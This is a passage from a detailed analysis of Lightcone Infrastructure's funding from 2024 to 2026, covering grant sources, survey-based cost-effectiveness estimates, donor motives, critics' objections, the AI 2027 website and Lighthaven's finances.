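He called this estimate "extremely" rough, and its accuracy depends on how much SFF gave in 2022. FTX gave about $3.9 million that year, and Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants came to $2.25 million a year if Lightcone spread them evenly. For one sixth to be right, SFF would need to have given about $3.1 million. If it gave only $1.5 million, the remaining share was closer to a tenth.

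The estimate also makes Lightcone's position look worse than it was. It leaves out individual donors and Lighthaven's income, and it treats the withheld money as a lasting loss, although the withholding had a limit. Lightcone also needed less money because it had cut its spending by more than half. Recusals do not worsen the figure, since they had been reducing SFF's grants all along. Any new money from SFF would count towards the $3 million target, because Lightcone included donations from every source in its total.

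### What Good Ventures reopened in 2025

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy posted an update to Berger's announcement. Good Ventures was now willing to fund research on the moral status of AI systems. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future, case by case.

The change on AI policy supports Habryka's 2024 claim that Open Philanthropy was very reluctant to fund anything associated with the American right. Good Ventures could hardly have widened what it would consider in 2025 unless it had been restricting it before, at least in AI policy. When Habryka made the claim, one commenter replied that it was false, and others pointed to a Norwegian think tank, the Niskanen Center in Washington and a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union as counterexamples. Habryka answered that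 Norwegian politics was beside the point, and the American Conservative Union grant dated from 2021, well before the shift he was describing.

The update did not mention rationality community building or Lightcone. Soon afterwards Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving to reflect its work with more than one donor. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures that year, to over $200 million.

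In principle, one of those donors could pay for a grant to Lightcone without involving Moskovitz. Berger said in 2024 that Open Philanthropy was open to such partnerships in the areas Good Ventures had left. Habryka doubted that they would work, because its staff might still protect Moskovitz's reputation when advising other donors. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have taken a public position on Lightcone since then. In December 2025, Habryka was still saying publicly that most large funders were unable to support Lightcone.

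## How readers judged the appeal and what followed

Lightcone now had to convince individuals that it was a good use of their money. In the 2024 appeal, Habryka wrote that he thought no organisation had been more cost-effective at reducing existential risk from AI over the previous five years, though he could not say so with great confidence. He also thought the wider community around LessWrong had probably done about as much harm as good, but he credited Lightcone with reducing the harm.

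### The Open Philanthropy surveys

Habryka's best evidence came from two surveys by Open Philanthropy. Its staff invited people they thought were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks and asked what had helped them start or improve that work. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave more weight to respondents whose work it expected to matter more, then compared each organisation's score with its cost:

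| Organisation | Cost per point of impact |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a summer programme for talented students | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

LessWrong came second to a programme run mostly by volunteers, whose $9 figure leaves out the value of the volunteers' time. But the list is short, and Open Philanthropy chose organisations partly because their budgets were easy to get. One organisation that had ranked below LessWrong asked Lightcone to leave it out, and Lightcone did.

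For 2023, Habryka had only the number of respondents who placed each item among their four most important influences. He divided these numbers by his own estimates of what each organisation spent between 2020 and early 2023. Lightcone got 6.8 mentions per $1 million and 80,000 Hours got 6.4.

He used different lengths of time for different rows. His results imply about 3.25 years for 80,000 Hours and the effective altruism conferences, 3.5 for Lightcone, and 3.6 for university groups. The last column below uses 3.25 years for all of them.

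| | Mentions | Spending per year | Habryka's mentions per $1M | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3M | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6M | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5M | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $6M | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The correction increases Lightcone's lead over 80,000 Hours from 6 per cent to 15 per cent, which is still small for figures this rough. The lead would disappear if Lightcone had really spent about $2.65 million a year. The 55 mentions also combine 40 for LessWrong with 15 for Lightcone's other work, so some respondents may be counted twice. On the other hand, Habryka left out 45 mentions of writing by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, though much of it is on the site.

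Habryka concluded that Lightcone was competitive with the best options, but that the case for first place was "kind of unstable". His conclusion seems fair for LessWrong. Lighthaven was about to take nearly half of the donors' money, but the surveys are little help in judging it because Lightcone bought the hotel only in November 2022, near the end of the period they covered.

To value the campus, Habryka relied on his estimate that each dollar of revenue represented $1.33 of value to clients. He used it again in December 2025, when Lightcone Infrastructure projected $3.1 million of event revenue for the year, which implied about $4.1 million of value against costs of $3.6 million. He called this conservative, but the ratio depends on Lightcone splitting the gains equally with its clients, and Lightcone had already begun to bargain harder. If an event costs Lightcone $100 to host and the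 client values it at $200, a price of $150 splits the gain equally, and each dollar of revenue represents $1.33 of value. At a price of $180, each dollar represents $1.11. At that ratio, the campus would be worth about $3.4 million to its clients, less than the $3.6 million it cost to run.

### What an extra dollar would buy

Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, thought that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for bringing people and knowledge into AI safety. He expected this to continue at least into the medium term and considered the surveys good evidence for it.

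He had two main reservations. The surveys asked about harm, but Open Philanthropy had invited people because of the work they now did, so those who answered had mostly benefited. Someone whom LessWrong had put off AI safety would probably not have been invited.

Rose's other reservation was that past results show the average effect of donations, but a new donor needs to know what additional money would achieve. Users write most of LessWrong without pay, so more staff might add little. He guessed that returns fell more steeply for LessWrong than for many other grantees, perhaps by 3 to 10 times, which he called "a very made-up number".

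Even the low end of that range could change the 2020 ranking. If an extra dollar to LessWrong bought a third as much as the average dollar had, LessWrong's cost per point would rise from $46 to $138, well above the $88 for 80,000 Hours if returns there stayed the same.

But most of the 2024 appeal was to keep Lightcone running, not to fund extra work. Without the money, Lightcone might have gone bankrupt. The average is a better guide in that case, because a donor who helps to save a site is paying for all of it. Rose's warning matters more for donations beyond what Lightcone needed to survive. He had no strong view on Lighthaven, but thought people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best options.

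### Why people gave

Many donors talked about what they owed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000, an amount he chose because it would roughly fund the website if everyone who used it followed the same rule. He thought money beyond the $3 million target would probably do more good elsewhere, and asked readers not to take his gift as a stronger endorsement than that.

Another donor, who had moved from academic mathematics into AI safety, tried to estimate the dollar value of what LessWrong had done for him. He started with its effect on his income, decided that this alone came to "a lot of dollars", and gave $5,000.

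These are good reasons to pay for something one uses, especially when everyone else can use it for free, but they don't show that Lightcone does more good than another charity. One reviewer compared Lightcone with other projects using invented numbers. If there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth 1 point, and Lightcone makes every one of them 20 per cent better, then supporting Lightcone is worth 2 points, twice as much as supporting an average project. But if the best policy work is worth 5 points, it is better to fund that. By this reasoning, Lightcone suits donors who don't know which kind of work is best.

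Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gave $10,000 with his wife. As a philosophy student, he had found that academic papers took him about ten times as long to write as LessWrong posts, and then took years to get a response. He expected the site to matter less in future, because people could now discuss advanced AI in many other places, but he still thought it was among the best places to donate.

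He was less sure that its influence had been good. He thought politicians might take the danger more seriously if they heard about it from well-known professors than from "nerdy weirdos", in which case the world might have been better off without LessWrong. He could also imagine that the professors had got their concerns from arguments that began on the site. Since he could not settle this, he gave more weight to the site's immediate effects and to the honesty of the people running it.

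His doubt also applies to some of Habryka's evidence. Habryka wrote that LessWrong had heavily influenced leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If so, the site has reached important people, but they are building the systems that many of its writers fear.

### Whether LessWrong harmed other blogs

A reader who posts as Czynski criticized the website most harshly and would have recommended donating to Lighthaven alone. Czynski thought LessWrong encouraged groupthink because it gives some users' votes more weight and lets authors moderate comments on their own posts. Czynski also argued that the site's growth proved little, since many of its posts and comments would otherwise have appeared on independent blogs, where Czynski thought the discussion was better.

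Another commenter checked two blogs to see how much discussion there had been before the 2017 relaunch. In the first three months of that year, one blog received 62 comments on 13 posts, more than half of them on a single political post. The other, by Zvi Mowshowitz, received 284 comments on 21 posts. The commenter then looked at a 17-post series that Mowshowitz published in 2020 on both his blog and LessWrong. The blog received 259 comments in two months, and the comments on LessWrong more than doubled the total.

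Mowshowitz's blog went from about 14 comments per post to about 15, which is evidence against the idea that LessWrong drew its commenters away. But the counts cover only two blogs, both of which survived, and leave out any that people abandoned or never started because LessWrong existed. Czynski answered that the comments on individual blogs were fewer but better, which counting cannot settle.

Seth Herd, another commenter, took the risk of groupthink seriously but donated anyway. He thought LessWrong users often engaged in depth with people they disagreed with, and he didn't know of anywhere else that did this as well for AI safety.

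### How Lightcone made up the shortfall

By the end of the fundraiser, about 600 donors had given just over $2 million. A few large gifts raised the average to a little over $3,000, including $150,000 from a donor known as drethelin and $100,000 from the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo.

Lightcone was still almost $1 million short, about the size of the deferred interest payment. Its backup plan was to borrow against the building next to Lighthaven, but lenders were offering poor rates. In mid-2025, SFF and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund gave it enough to avoid the loan. The payment had been due in March, so either Tallinn waited a few months longer or Lightcone paid him from the public donations and used the grants to replace that money.

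Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Lightcone Infrastructure* lists SFF's 2025 award to Lightcone as $1,311,000, in two parts of $661,000 and $650,000. The second part is exactly 25 per cent of $2.6 million, the match Lightcone had applied for in its next appeal, so that money was probably not available in mid-2025. If Tallinn withheld half of the first part under the settlement arrangement, Lightcone received about $330,000. The Infrastructure Fund and other donors would then have given most of the missing million.

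The Infrastructure Fund's grant also supports Habryka's 2024 claim that the fund would think well of Lightcone. He did not expect a second grant. The fund was becoming part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he thought its new leaders would worry more about being associated with Lightcone.

Total spending for 2025 was close to the forecast. The 2024 budget implied that donors would need to cover about $2.9 million, and the actual figure was $3.1 million:

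| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven's loss, before the deferred interest | $0.05M | $0.4M |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.85M | $1.7M |
| Deferred interest | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Total | $2.9M | $3.1M |

The campus lost more than Habryka had expected, but Lightcone spent about $150,000 less on everything else.

### AI 2027 and the new case for Lightcone

In December 2025 Habryka had a new project to show donors, the website Lightcone had designed for *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's group had published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how powerful AI might develop, that April. About 5 million people visited the site in 2025, slightly more than visited LessWrong.

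Habryka compared *AI 2027* with 80,000 Hours, which had a budget of about $15 million and had reported 579,000 hours of audience attention. Visitors had spent 745,000 hours on the *AI 2027* site, so he argued that anyone who thought 80,000 Hours was worth its budget should value *AI 2027* at $15 million or more. He gave Lightcone 30 per cent of the credit, or $4.5 million, which he said would justify Lightcone's whole budget two to three times over.

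The result depends heavily on that 30 per cent. The AI Futures Project put Lightcone's share closer to 15 per cent, or $2.25 million. That would just cover the $2 million Lightcone needs in a normal year, but not the $3.1 million it used in 2025. The method also treats every hour of attention as equally valuable, and 80,000 Hours does more than publish. Habryka called the method a rough check. He thought *AI 2027* had probably done good, but he also thought it predicted advanced AI too soon and was far too optimistic about how easily people could control such AI.

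### The December 2025 appeal

Lightcone asked for $2 million to continue as before and hoped to raise $3 million. It had less than a month's money in the bank. Habryka expected to close Lightcone and start selling Lighthaven if it could not raise at least $1.4 million or get firm promises of more. At $1.4 million it could stay open by mortgaging the neighbouring building. He estimated that this would cost about $70,000 a year in interest, and another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income because of limits on how Lightcone could use the property.

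Scott Alexander recommended the appeal in *Open Thread 413* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He described Lightcone as a rare chance to support both an effective charity and one's local community. He also disclosed that Lightcone lets his readers hold meetups at Lighthaven.

One critic said that a website of LessWrong's size could run on a tenth of the money, or even a hundredth. Habryka replied that this might be true of an ordinary forum with no moderators, but that such forums rarely last. Moderation had become harder because people were submitting so much AI-generated text. Still, Lightcone had some choice about how much to spend. Rebuilding the site's software in 2025 took about eight months of staff time, or roughly $150,000 at the 2024 budget's rates. Habryka said his staff disagreed about whether to do it.

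### Why Richard Ngo stopped giving

Ngo decided not to give again. He still thought LessWrong was great and deserved money, but he was unenthusiastic about most of Lightcone's other work, especially its campaigns to influence the public. One example was the website Lightcone built in a week for *Deciding to Win*, a report urging the Democratic Party to adopt more popular positions. The site thanked many people but did not mention Lightcone, and the report's team asked Lightcone to tell donors that hiring it was not an endorsement. Ngo thought it was a fragile strategy for Lightcone to work so hard for people who didn't want to be associated with it.

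His deeper objection was that Lightcone makes other people more effective, and there were few people he wanted to make more effective. He would have preferred someone else to run Lighthaven, one or two people to maintain LessWrong, and the rest of the team to do their own research or build something new.

A Lightcone staff member who posts as Raemon answered that usually only one or two of the core team focused on LessWrong anyway. He planned to spend the year trying to "wake up the world" to AI. Ngo replied that the AI companies would do that without help. Raemon pointed out that they would not necessarily do it well. Ngo agreed and refined his view, saying that new AI systems would get everyone's attention, so Lightcone should work out what to tell people once they were listening.

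Ngo doubted that most of the people Lightcone helps were doing the right things. That objection is hard to answer with survey results or hours of attention, which measure how much Lightcone helps those people.

### Mikhail Samin's case against donating

Mikhail Samin, a former donor, argued that nobody should fund Lightcone as a way to improve the world. Lightcone included a summary of his argument in its appeal. Like the other critic, he thought LessWrong could cost much less. He also said he regretted dealing with Habryka. He had told Habryka about another group's plans, hoping the two would cooperate, and then asked him not to use the information against that group. Habryka refused, and said people should ask for confidentiality before sharing information. Samin did not identify the group or the plans, so outsiders can't tell how much harm this could have done.

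Samin's main complaint was about Lighthaven's clients. An outside group had invited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to speak at an event there. Samin said that some donors had given because they believed the campus would help prevent a disaster from AI, and felt misled when they learned that Lightcone was willing to rent it to AI companies. He quoted a 2024 comment in which Habryka said he would rent to them for a fair price, "and maybe somewhat more as a tax".

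Habryka objected strongly to the suggestion that Lighthaven was a neutral business. He said that Lightcone looked for clients whose work it valued and charged "potentially enormous" premiums to those it thought were doing harm. Google DeepMind's alignment team would probably get a large discount, Anthropic's would pay a little extra, and an OpenAI team working on more powerful systems would pay much more. He would not stop clients from inviting speakers he disagreed with, because he thought doing so would pressure everyone near him to conform.

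He also insisted that his policy had not changed. That could be true if the "tax" always depended on the client, but someone who read only the 2024 comment would have expected a much smaller tax. Samin's point that donors should know the policy before they give is fair. Donors now know roughly which clients Lightcone would charge more, but not how much more.

### The result, and the campus in 2026

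Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, the appeal's main donation page, showed $1,457,155 raised by June 2026, against a goal of $2 million. SFF's reduced match would add about $180,000 if that total did not already include it. Some donors gave through other channels, such as a British charity that handles gifts to American nonprofits. Lightcone passed the $1.4 million it needed to survive, but these figures do not show whether it reached $2 million.

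Lightcone also had to replace its biggest client. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had booked Lighthaven for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the campus's revenue, but was moving its summer programme to its own building. Habryka still expected revenue to rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026, because most other clients paid more per day. But if new bookings replaced only half of what MATS had paid, Lightcone would have to find another $600,000, minus whatever it saved on running costs. He told readers that, for many weeks of the year, he would value a $100,000 event booking at Lighthaven about as highly as a $70,000 donation.
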